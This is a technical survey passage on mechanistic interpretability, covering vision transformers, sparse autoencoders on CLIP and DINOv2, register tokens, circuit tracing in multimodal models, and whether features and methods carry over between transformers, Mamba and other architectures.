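Joseph's *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* introduced Prisma, a free library that brings standard language-model tools to vision transformers. One tool, adapted from the logit lens, applies the model's classifier to every patch and shows each answer as an emoji. During training, the classifier was used only on the class token. In a picture of a cat sitting in a toilet, the patches on the cat were labeled "cat" and those on the toilet "toilet". The model had learned where the objects were, though its training required only one label per picture. The lens also showed the prediction changing with depth, from a dog before one layer to a cat before the next.

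Other researchers apply the lens only to the class token, which is closer to how the model uses its classifier. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) did this for a 24-layer vision transformer on 5,000 images. The model's top prediction tended to settle at an earlier layer than its second, and its second earlier than its third, as in language models. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) used the same method to find the layer at which the correct class first becomes the top prediction.

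Activation patching also worked on image models. Joseph found one attention head where patching the class token's activation switched the prediction from a tabby cat to a Border collie. It was still an open question whether the head has the same effect on other pictures, so the result suggests where to look for a circuit but doesn't establish one.

### Dictionaries for CLIP and DINOv2

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained autoencoders on several layers of CLIP, with dictionaries from 1 to 64 times as wide as the original vectors. They proposed a score for how close a feature comes to having a single meaning. The score is the average similarity between pairs of pictures, as measured by another image model, DINOv2, with each pair weighted by how strongly both pictures activate the feature. In a study, 71 people chose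 which of two sets of pictures was more focused. Their choices agreed with the score 79% of the time, and 93.5% of the time when the two sets' scores were far apart.

The best original coordinate scored 0.01 in every layer, while the best autoencoder feature scored at least 0.57, and 1.00 in the widest dictionaries. Even with no more features than coordinates, about 90% of the features scored higher than the original coordinates.

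That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The originals were mostly coordinates of the residual stream, and there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to have a meaning. The score also rescales each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1. If a coordinate ranges from −4 to 4, a picture with an activation of 0 gets a weight of 0.5, so nearly every picture affects the score. An autoencoder feature is zero on most pictures, so those pictures have no effect. The scoring method therefore almost guarantees a low score for the coordinates. The human judgements are better evidence because people compared only the 16 pictures that activated each unit most.

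The share of features with high scores peaked at 4 times the original width, so adding features beyond that did not make the typical feature cleaner. Stricter sparsity did make it cleaner, but the autoencoder explained only 31% of the variation in the activations with one active feature, compared with 75% with 50.

Pach and colleagues also tested whether features affect behaviour. They used LLaVA, a chatbot that accepts pictures and passes CLIP's patch vectors to a language model. They gave it a blank white picture and asked for a love poem. As they raised a feature for pencils in CLIP, the result gradually became a poem about pencils. In a broader test, they raised each of 1,000 features in turn, asked LLaVA for one word describing the blank picture, and measured how similar that word was to the pictures that most activate the feature. The average similarity rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For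 comparison, random pairs of a picture and a class name scored 0.185 and correct pairs scored 0.283, so the intervention closed about two thirds of the gap between the starting score and the score for correct pairs.

DINOv2, which Meta released in 2023, learned from pictures without labels or captions, so no vocabulary shaped its features. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 32,000 features on its activations. The dictionary explained over 88% of the variation with eight features active per token. To keep features stable between runs, they required each feature's direction to be a mixture of real activations.

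The 50 DINOv2 features that matter most for marking the outlines of objects all respond to edges and contours. The features that matter for estimating depth fall into three main families, which respond to converging lines, soft shadows and abrupt changes in texture. Painters and vision scientists have long known these as cues to depth, yet DINOv2 had no training in three dimensions.

Fel and colleagues found that one of the most important features for recognising rabbits responded everywhere except on the rabbit. It stopped responding when they removed the rabbit from the picture, so it was not simply detecting the background. They found similar features for foxes and cats and called them "Elsewhere" concepts. A heat map of such a feature would wrongly suggest that the model recognises rabbits by the grass around them. A patch's vector, like a token's, can therefore hold information about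 another part of the input.

Fel and colleagues also question whether single directions are the right description. If a model only needed to fit in as many features as possible, the directions should spread out evenly, but the learned directions clustered more than random ones do. Some pairs were nearly opposite, such as the directions for white and black shirts. The opposite pairs are largely compatible with superposition, since Elhage and colleagues' toy model produced them for features that never occur together. The clustering is harder to reconcile with superposition, though the autoencoder may have caused some of it by assigning more features to the directions in which activations vary most.

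Fel and colleagues propose an alternative hypothesis based on attention. An attention head outputs a weighted average, which always lies between the vectors being averaged. A token might therefore combine several positions between landmarks, such as a rabbit among animals and brown among colours.

### Patches that serve as scratch space

The attention maps of many vision transformers contain bright spots in empty parts of the picture, such as plain sky. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced them to a few patches whose vectors are about ten times as long as the others. In the largest DINOv2 model, these made up 2.4% of patches. They appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training, and only in the larger versions of the model.

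Darcet and colleagues used linear probes to find out what these vectors contain. A probe could identify a normal patch's position 41.7% of the time, but a long-vector patch's position only 22.8% of the time. The long vectors were also worse for reconstructing the patch's own pixels. But they were much better for classifying the whole picture:

| Token given to the probe | ImageNet (%) | Aircraft models (%) | Car models (%) |
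|---|---|---|---|
| Normal patch | 65.8 | 17.1 | 10.8 |
| Patch with a long vector | 69.0 | 79.1 | 85.2 |
| Class token | 86.0 | 87.3 | 91.5 |

"Vision Transformers Need Registers" concluded that the model reuses patches with little information of their own to store information about the whole picture. The paper tested this by training models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. The unusually long vectors found at the reused patches then disappeared. A method that finds objects from DINOv2's patch vectors succeeded on 55.4% of pictures in one dataset, up from 35.3% without registers. For a version of CLIP, the same measure fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

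Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found the mechanism that produces the long vectors. In one version of CLIP, these vectors appear right after the MLP in layer 6, and fewer than ten neurons there seem to drive them. The researchers took each such neuron's highest activation, copied it to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. This moved the long vector to the chosen patch, and they could also arrange several long vectors in the shape of a heart. The same change to random neurons had little effect.

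They then added one blank token to a trained model and moved the long vectors there. This cleaned up the attention maps without any retraining, and on DINOv2 the added token classified images as accurately as the long-vector patches did (84.5% on ImageNet). Setting the neurons to zero instead reduced CLIP's accuracy by about 20%, so the model needs the long vectors somewhere.

This result is unusually complete because the researchers could control the behaviour as well as explain it. It also shows a limit of asking what each neuron detects, as the Distill team did. These neurons do not detect anything in the ordinary sense, and pictures that activate them would show only dull backgrounds. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in language models, which direct a great deal of attention to a few tokens with long vectors. An earlier translation model had also used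 extra memory tokens like the registers.

How common the problem is depends partly on how outliers are defined. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the longest 2% of vectors in each model as outliers. This rule finds outliers in every model, so researchers still have to check whether those outliers behave differently from other patches.

Fel and colleagues found hundreds of features active only on DINOv2's registers, and just one active only on the class token. The register features they inspected responded to properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur and artistic style.

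### No dictionary for patches

The logit lens works on text because every token has an entry in the model's vocabulary. Image patches have no such vocabulary, so Joseph used the thousand ImageNet categories instead. The lens then labelled the centre of a green apple "bagel" and some children "abaya", a kind of robe. A better list would not solve the problem, because a yellow patch on a goldfinch could stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". CLIP partly avoids this difficulty because it learned from captions, but its labels can still only come from the sentences a researcher supplies.

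Other methods depend on the order of the tokens. Induction heads copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, but an image has no natural next patch, and patches exchange information in both directions. In early 2024, Joseph listed as an open problem whether vision transformers have anything like induction heads.

Causal tests are also harder on image models. To study how GPT-2 chooses a name, researchers could swap one name for another without changing the rest of the sentence. Covering a dog in an image with a grey square removes the dog but adds a square, and the model may react to the square. In *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rudman blames the slow progress of causal work on models that combine pictures and text on the lack of good ways to corrupt images.

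Images are easier to interpret than text in other respects. A person can judge 16 pictures at a glance, whereas a word usually makes sense only with its surrounding text. Because pixels are continuous, Gorton could also apply feature visualisation to autoencoder features. Feature visualisation has been less useful for vision transformers, for which Zimmermann and colleagues found no generally accepted method.

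Image models lack a vocabulary for labelling their vectors, but chatbots that accept pictures can use their language model's vocabulary. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that this works because the language model processes patch vectors alongside words. In LLaVA, the patches come before the question and can't attend to it, so the labels depend only on the picture. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) found that different objects become readable at different layers. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) found that picture vectors match the language model's features better in the middle and late layers than in the early ones.

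The labels are often poor, including word fragments, punctuation and unrelated Chinese characters. *LatentLens* (2026) therefore compares each patch's vector with the vectors that words have in real sentences. For a patch showing a church tower, it returned phrases such as "large tower with clocks" at every layer, while the logit lens gave readable words only at a late layer. This suggests that the early layers seemed empty partly because the logit lens decoded them poorly.

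### Tracing circuits in pictures

*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) applies automated circuit discovery to vision transformers, using a search much like ACDC's. It mainly adapts the altered input, which must remove the evidence for an object while still looking like a real picture. It then uses the resulting circuits as a basis for steering the model.

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) applies the replacement method that Anthropic used on Claude. It splits each layer's reconstructed output into shares from that layer and the ones before it. If three layers have shares of 0.7, 0.5 and −0.2, the third partly cancels the other two.

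Image generators pose a further problem because most start with noise and remove it over many steps, so a component may do different things at different steps. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to SDXL Turbo, a generator that needs only a few steps. Bartosz Cywiński and Kamil Deja used autoencoders to make a generator unlearn chosen concepts. *DifFRACT* (2026) traced circuits in FLUX.1, a transformer-based generator, using transcoders that take the current step into account. As in language models, each circuit graph describes a single prompt.

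In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) made attribution graphs for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that processes both pictures and text. An image network condenses each picture from 4,096 patches to 256 tokens, which the 34-layer language model then processes. The researchers trained a transcoder for every MLP layer on text, captioned pictures and questions about pictures. Features that combined a visual and a verbal concept appeared only in the higher layers. Their case studies include a visual arithmetic problem, an association between Mars and a space shuttle, and the model's mistakes about a hand with six fingers. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the nouns and adjectives in a caption depend on a small number of image regions.

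Yang and colleagues could directly interpret a feature's activations on words, but not its activations on image tokens. To see which part of the picture an image token represents, they used attention rollout, which has the same gaps here as on text. People worked out the circuits by hand. Yang and colleagues tested these circuits by changing features in the replacement model and judging the results by eye. Lindsey and colleagues had intervened on Claude itself. Because Yang and colleagues' experiments were on Gemma's replacement, they are weaker evidence about Gemma itself.

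## Do the same features and methods hold in other architectures?

Sparse autoencoders have found understandable features in InceptionV1, CLIP and several language models. This shows that the method works on all of them, but not that the networks learned the same features. Two networks might also learn the same features but differ so much in design that a tool made for one can't be used on the other. Even when networks share features, they may compute them with different circuits. For example, two networks could both represent the sum of two digits, although one adds the digits and the other has memorised a table.

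### Curve detectors in four networks

When Olah and colleagues proposed universality in 2020, they had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, which respond to a contrast between fine detail and smoothness, in four convolutional networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a 50-layer ResNet. They had also seen a couple of low-level features recur in models trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. All this evidence concerned simple features, so it did little to show whether networks also share something like a dog-head circuit.

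They also explained why a correlation between neurons in two networks doesn't show that the neurons detect the same feature. A detector for fur texture and one for a dog's body, for example, respond to many of the same photographs. To show that two networks share a circuit, a researcher would need to find the same features over several layers of both networks and the same pattern of weights between those features.

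*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) reviews other tests of whether networks learn alike. In 2015 Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined the early layers of one image network to the later layers of another, with a small trained layer in between to translate. A network trained on ImageNet and one trained on Places365 still performed well when joined, and early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. In 2023 Amil Dravid and colleagues found "Rosetta Neurons", which respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models. Joining networks gives weaker evidence of shared neurons than these matches do, because the translating layer can rearrange the information. It shows only that the second network can use what the first one computed.

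In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues described "multimodal neurons" in CLIP's image network, including one that responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and pictures of the word "spider". But CLIP learned from captions as well as pictures, so these neurons can't show that a network trained only on pictures and one trained only on text would learn the same concepts.

In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 language models trained from different random starting points and found matches for only 1 to 5% of neurons. The models could still share features, because each training run may spread the same features differently over many neurons.

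### Matching a transformer's features with Mamba's

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared features directly in two small language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Pythia is a transformer. Mamba is a state-space model, a modern kind of recurrent network, and has no attention heads. Each of its layers keeps a state of fixed size and updates it at every token. In simplified form,

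hᵢ = aᵢ hᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ cᵢ

where hᵢ is the state after token i, cᵢ is the new information, and aᵢ and bᵢ set how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new information to add. Both depend on the text. Mamba's layers add their results to a residual stream, as a transformer's do.

The two models had the same training data and tokens. Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every layer of each model and ran both models on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated with it most strongly. They also ran two comparisons without Mamba, to see how much the features vary when the architecture stays the same:

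| What they compared Pythia's features with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Features from new autoencoders on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Features of a Pythia model trained from another random start | 0.76 |
| Features of Mamba | 0.74 |

Features differed little more between architectures than between training runs of the same architecture. Matching features tended to appear at the same relative depth. A feature in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 layers usually matched one around layer 12 of Mamba's 24. When the researchers compared neurons instead of features, they found almost no similarity.

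The gap between 0.76 and 0.74 may understate the effect of architecture. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each Pythia feature had about 590,000 possible matches in Mamba but only 295,000 in the other Pythia model. With more candidates, the best match is likely to be closer by chance alone, though neighbouring layers have similar features, which probably limits this advantage.

A bigger concern is that correlations close to 1 mostly came from features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark. Bricken and colleagues had found many single-token features even in a model with shuffled weights, so these features are weak evidence of what two models have learned. More complex features are more interesting, but they typically scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and the evidence that they match is less clear. Two features with a correlation in this range might respond to different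 examples of the same theme, or they might represent different things that often occur together.

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about circuits. It reports an activation similarity of 0.78 between Mamba and a transformer but a functional similarity of 0.23, and finds that only 5% of features transfer. The two papers use different measures, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Wang and colleagues' correlations measured only when features were active, and features can be active on the same text without playing the same role in the computation.

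### The platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues made the much broader proposal that networks with different training goals and different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the idea after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, pictures and text are the shadows, and the shared model describes the world that casts them.

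They gave three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also proved a version of the claim for an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. For the networks they considered, the best solution makes the similarity between observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to

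log (P(a given b) / P(a))

If a occurs 10% of the time in general but 40% of the time near b, the similarity between a and b is log 4, or about 1.39. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, the pictures occur together as often as the descriptions do, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on text will learn the same similarities. But a picture can be described in many ways, and some things are hard to show in a picture, such as Huh and colleagues' example, "I believe in the freedom of speech".

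To test the hypothesis on real models, they needed a way to compare a picture's vector with a caption's. They used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model, then the ten captions most similar to its own according to a language model. The score is the share of items that appear in both lists:

score = (number of shared neighbours) / k, with k = 10

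If the lists have two items in common, the score is 0.2. Random lists would score about 0.01. The measure uses only similarities between items, so rotating all the vectors in one model would not change the score. It therefore does not test whether two models have the same neurons.

Language models that predicted text better also had representations more similar to those of vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. But the highest similarity score between a language model and a vision model was 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this reflected strong similarity obscured by noise or weak similarity with major differences still to explain.

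### Checking the neighbours again

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports that some similarity measures give larger models higher scores even when there is no real similarity. Wider models have longer vectors, and with only 1,024 samples, long random vectors can appear related by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, so a model with more layers has more chances at a high score.

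Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions, so that each picture had the wrong one, and recalculating the best score many times. They then adjusted the real score s:

adjusted score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ

where τ is the threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.44 if τ is 0.1 but only 0.17 if τ is 0.4.

After this correction, most of the convergence disappeared in measures that compare the overall arrangement of vectors. On one common measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are close to each other but not on the distances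 between them.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned even this agreement between vision and language models. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car, so two models can agree because there is no closer match. With more pictures, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make for a language model. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour in 125. That is still far above chance, but pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62, so the measure can still detect agreement in a collection of this size.

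The score stayed stable as the collection grew if the list of neighbours always covered 1% of it. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the neighbourhoods Gröger and colleagues called local are fairly coarse. Vision and language models seem to agree on broad categories, such as cars, but not on how to arrange the items within them. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions doesn't explain the whole difference.

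Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models no longer followed the trend that Huh and colleagues had found, but the trend partly continued on two tests closer to ordinary text prediction.

Researchers still disagree about what converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that, after correction for chance, models agree about which items are related on both a small and a large scale, and that this agreement generally grows with model size. The convergence weakens substantially as the test requires distances to match more closely. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the idealised proof predicts equal distances, which the nearest-neighbour score does not measure. None of these papers gives good evidence for a single shared geometry.

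Even if models' lists of neighbours agreed perfectly, circuits researchers would still need to find out which features make a model treat two cars as similar, and how the model computes those features. Barez and colleagues therefore distinguish weak universality, in which models use the same algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, from strong universality, in which their internal representations also converge. They consider weak universality better supported, citing attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models.

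### Reading a recurrent model through its residual stream

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested three interpretability methods developed for transformers on Mamba and RWKV, two modern recurrent architectures. The methods work on the residual stream, which both architectures have, and do not require attention heads.

The logit lens and the tuned lens worked much the same on recurrent models as on transformers. At every layer, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens, and its predictions improved with depth. In Mamba's earliest layers, the lenses mostly showed the input token. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to these Mamba models using the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, a design choice unrelated to recurrence.

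Probes also transferred to Mamba. The researchers trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a prompt and correct ones when "Alice" did. They trained linear probes on easy prompts with "Alice" and tested whether the probes could find the correct answer on hard prompts with "Bob". On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the best simple probe averaged 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on a transformer of similar size. Scores varied widely between tasks, and on two of the arithmetic tasks, probes did about the same as guessing on both models.

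The third method, steering, adds a direction to the residual stream to make a behaviour more or less likely. Researchers find the direction by subtracting the average activation on examples without the behaviour from the average on examples with it. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in the comparable transformer, and it had little effect on some behaviours in either model.

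Paulo and colleagues expected recurrent models to be easier to steer, because their state compresses everything the model has read. They adapted the steering method to add a direction to the state itself. This worked, and in one example it made RWKV tell a story about dogs in French. But steering the state and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because a change to the stream already alters the state. The adaptation did not clearly make recurrent models easier to steer than transformers.

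### Induction without attention heads

Circuit methods depend more on the architecture. Mamba has no attention patterns, and it lacks the query, key, value and output matrices that Elhage and colleagues multiplied together to get the tables they read. Its neurons also have no clear counterpart in a transformer's MLP layers, so Wang and colleagues matched autoencoder features instead of neurons.

Researchers can, however, calculate something similar to an attention pattern. If the state starts at zero, writing out the update rule for three tokens gives

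h₃ = a₃a₂b₁c₁ + a₃b₂c₂ + b₃c₃

If every a is 0.5 and every b is 1, the three tokens contribute to the state with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. In 2024 Ameen Ali and colleagues used this kind of expansion to describe a hidden form of attention in Mamba. Unlike attention weights, these weights don't have to add up to 1, and each number in the state can have its own set.

Wang and colleagues used path patching, the method behind the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, to find out how Mamba repeats a sequence. They had to choose new things to patch, namely the states and the inputs to a small convolution in each layer that mixes each token with the three before it. In the "Dursley" example from the two-layer transformer, the circuit they found would work as follows:

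1. At "ley", the convolution in layer 17 combines information from the two preceding tokens, "D" and "urs".
2. The layer writes the combination into its state, which carries it forward.
3. When "D" appears again, the model uses it to look up "urs" in the state.
4. The model raises the score of "urs" as the next token.

Mamba's circuit, like the transformer's induction circuit, stores a token together with the one before it and later looks up the pair. But the transformer combines the two tokens at the position of the second, whereas Mamba combines them one token later. Wang and colleagues saw the same delay in preliminary work on the indirect-object task and could not explain it, since Mamba's architecture would allow it to store the pair immediately.

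This is better evidence for a shared algorithm than matching features would be, because the researchers changed the activations and traced the effects. But it comes from one simple behaviour in one small Mamba model, and they compared the circuits by description rather than with a quantitative measure. Even networks with the same architecture can differ in the details. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks on a family of mathematical operations and found that they all used the same general algorithm, but the particular components varied between training runs. A researcher who knew the algorithm would still have needed to examine each network to find out which version it used.

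### When the route changes during the experiment

Many recent language models are transformers with a changed MLP layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, several smaller MLPs, called experts, replace the usual one, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Barez and colleagues note that this complicates activation patching. A patched activation can change which experts later routers select, so a change in the output may come from the information in the activation, the new selection of experts, or both.

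One possible remedy is to hold the routers' original choices fixed, as attribution graphs do with attention patterns, but the experiment then misses any effect that works by changing the route. The number of possible routes also makes circuits harder to find. A router that picks 2 of 8 experts has 28 possible choices at each layer, while one that picks 8 of 256 has more than 400 trillion. Some tools avoid this difficulty, such as Achtibat and colleagues' version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which worked on Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model.

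Diffusion language models differ more fundamentally because they fill in many positions at once and refine the text over several steps, instead of writing one token after another. Much circuit research measures a component's effect on the score of the next token, such as "Mary" or "John". In a diffusion model, researchers must also choose which position to measure and, as with image generators, at which step. Barez and colleagues say that work on these models' internals has begun but that a mechanistic understanding is still lacking.

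Hybrid models combine attention layers with recurrent ones. Paulo and colleagues excluded one such model, StripedHyena, from their tests because its attention layers disqualified it under their definition of a recurrent network. Their results suggest that methods based on the residual stream would be easiest to apply to hybrids, but finding a full circuit would probably require tracing information through both attention heads and recurrent states.

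Some experimental models reason in their activations, passing them back through the network several times before producing a token. The logit lens can still turn each intermediate vector into words, but training may never have required those vectors to be in a form the unembedding can decode. If the lens returned nonsense, a researcher could not conclude that the model had done no reasoning there.

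## Was it better to bet on methods or on architectures?

Interpretability tools can take months or years to build, and by the time they are ready, engineers may have moved on to another kind of network. Researchers can bet on methods, by developing techniques and concepts that should work on many kinds of network, or on architectures, by building detailed knowledge or tools whose value depends on one kind of network staying in use. Developing linear probes is mostly a bet on methods. Labelling the neurons of InceptionV1 was an extreme bet on an architecture, because the labels apply to a single trained network.

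### Hidden dependence on an architecture

Most projects bet partly on a method and partly on an architecture, and researchers often can't tell how much a method depends on the architecture until they try it on another one. Feature visualisation seemed general because its only obvious requirement was a gradient, but it also needs inputs that can change gradually, and tokens are discrete.

Studying a network neuron by neuron also depended on convolution, which reuses each detector across the image. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah estimated that this reuse might leave 10,000 times fewer distinct neurons to study than in a comparable biological network. He said it made it easy to look at every neuron, which would otherwise have been impossible.

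A tool can also depend less on its architecture than people think. The logit lens started as a way to read GPT-2, a transformer, but it also worked on Mamba because it needs only a residual stream and an unembedding. The formulas that separate which tokens an attention head attends to from what it copies do require attention heads. This bet on architecture has stayed useful for five years because transformers have stayed in use.

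### What became of ten ideas and tools

| Idea or tool | What it depends on | Outcome for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Features as directions | Layers of activations | Kept, still without an agreed definition |
| Superposition | Many features, few of them active at once | Kept, and now more central |
| Circuits | Parts with connections between them | Kept, though the parts vary |
| Single neurons as the unit of study | Neurons with one main meaning | Mostly replaced by learned features |
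| Feature visualisation | Inputs that can change gradually | Adapted to tokens, seldom used |
| Reading weights | Connections between parts with known meanings | Adapted for attention heads, mostly replaced in large models |
| Catalogue of InceptionV1's neurons | One trained network | Left behind |
| Saliency maps | Output that varies smoothly with the input | Adapted, now also for internal activations |
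| Linear probes | Labelled examples | Kept, with better controls |
| Activation patching | Pairs of inputs that differ in one respect | Began in language research, later adapted for images |

The ideas and tools that depended least on pixels and convolution transferred best to language models. This was harder to see in 2020, when nobody knew how rarely a language model's neurons would have one clear meaning.

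Concepts also transferred better than tools, partly because they are vaguer. Researchers can keep the claim that networks contain circuits through almost any change of architecture, since they can redefine what counts as a part. They had no such freedom with feature visualisation, which either produces an informative input or doesn't.

### What people expected in 2020 and 2021

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues explained why universality mattered for research strategy. If it held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and find the same entries in one model after another. If it was mostly false, they would have to rely on a few important models staying the same. There might also be intermediate cases, where some lessons carry over and researchers have to learn others from scratch.

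The in-between case, in which some lessons from vision networks carry over to language models and others don't, is closest to what happened. But that case covers almost every possible outcome, and Olah and colleagues didn't predict which lessons would carry over.

Olah was more specific in the 80,000 Hours interview a year later. He saw no fundamental reason why circuit analysis should fail on language models. He expected their MLP layers to contain features, as vision networks do, and thought the framework mainly had to be extended to attention heads. His team had already reverse engineered a couple of simple circuits, which had seemed "quite easy". But he had only recently switched to language models and called himself an amateur in the area. His greatest fear was that the approach would not scale to large networks, and he put his optimism at perhaps a little above 50%.

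He was right about attention heads, which his team could interpret within the year. MLP layers were much harder to interpret than he had forecast, largely because of polysemantic neurons, a worry he had raised in the same interview.

Olah also expected features to become crisper and easier to understand as models grew, based on his experience with vision. Small networks that recognise handwritten digits can be very hard to understand, AlexNet is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 is easier still.

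In an exchange quoted in *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, Neel Nanda objected that language models show the opposite pattern, since one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones. Olah replied that his idea was a vague intuition from around 2017 and might reflect a quirk of vision models, or just of the ones he had studied. He thought superposition was the main difficulty in language models, where features are typically active much more rarely than in vision models.

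Nanda's point is strongest for transformers without MLP layers, because the typical neuron could not be interpreted even in a one-layer transformer with an MLP layer. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the trend in vision did not continue beyond InceptionV1.

In *Interpretability* (October 2021), Olah described the research he wanted to see for a request for proposals from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. He asked for methods that would work on standard, widely used networks, which was a bet on methods. But he also encouraged detailed studies of particular features and circuits. He argued that these often recur across models, so each one provides a "foothold" for understanding future models.

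Detailed knowledge of InceptionV1's features helped later research on vision networks. In 2024, for example, Liv Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1 and used its known curve detectors to check the results. That knowledge was much less useful for studying language models, which process text rather than images.

Olah also hoped that language models would contain regularities like the rotated copies of curve detectors, which had simplified some vision circuits by as much as a factor of 50. In his fictional example of success, a couple of large families of neurons explained most of a language model. Instead, the dictionaries of 2024 contained tens of millions of features for a single model.

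### Was vision a good training ground?

The years spent on vision were arguably worthwhile because they provided the right concepts with relatively little work. InceptionV1 had few enough neurons for a small team to survey, and a person can judge a picture at a glance. Olah's team also first proposed superposition in its work on InceptionV1.

Olah and colleagues mention thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons in vision networks, yet the ideas that carried over to language models would fit on a few pages. Those hours may still have been necessary to make the ideas credible. Olah told 80,000 Hours that he studied circuits partly to show that people could understand a neural network at all, so that society would consider the work worth funding. A convincing demonstration can serve that purpose even if people stop using the network.

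Work on vision networks also encouraged researchers to see the single neuron as a natural unit of study and to expect larger models to be easier to interpret, lessons they later had to unlearn.

A less favourable view is that language researchers would have managed without the work on InceptionV1. They had probes and activation patching before the circuits researchers arrived, and some of the underlying ideas are much older. Barez and colleagues trace the idea that a network can spread one concept over many units to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. In the 1990s, researchers extracted finite state automata from recurrent networks. These are simple machines that move between a fixed set of states. By 2015, Andrej Karpathy and colleagues had found neurons in recurrent networks that kept track of quotation marks and brackets.

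Saphra and Wiegreffe call the circuits approach crucial and novel within computer vision, but "a direct continuation of the existing field" within language research. The table supports their view as far as tools are concerned.

The argument is weaker for aims. The first account of induction heads tried to explain how several components of a transformer combine into an algorithm, which language researchers had seldom attempted before 2021. So vision research seems to have contributed this aim and a vocabulary, while language research contributed many of the tools. Someone studying recurrent language models might have formed the same aim, but there is no way to test this.

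### The case for going back to pictures

Some researchers think image models are still the better place to develop methods. An image generator can have far fewer parameters than a comparably impressive language model, which leaves less to explain. The correct output of an image model is also sometimes known exactly. A network trained to compress and rebuild a picture should return the same picture, whereas nobody knows the ideal probability for each next word in a novel.

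Another argument is that researchers studying language models are tempted to look only for concepts that already have names. For example, they search for the circuit that identifies indirect objects because grammar books describe indirect objects. Many regularities in images have no name, so researchers studying vision models would have to learn to deal with unfamiliar features, which advanced language models may also contain.

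*Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a reply to Olah's 2021 proposal, made a related argument for staying with small, convenient examples. It objected that it was too early to worry about scale, since people deeply understood very little beyond low-level vision and could go much further even there.

Since 2021, however, most methods have moved from language models to image models, including sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation patching and transcoders. Clean causal experiments are harder on images than on text. A commenter in the discussion of Olah's intuition suggested that discrete inputs may lead networks to learn cleaner algorithms, since an image model has to use many parameters to turn pixels into anything meaningful.

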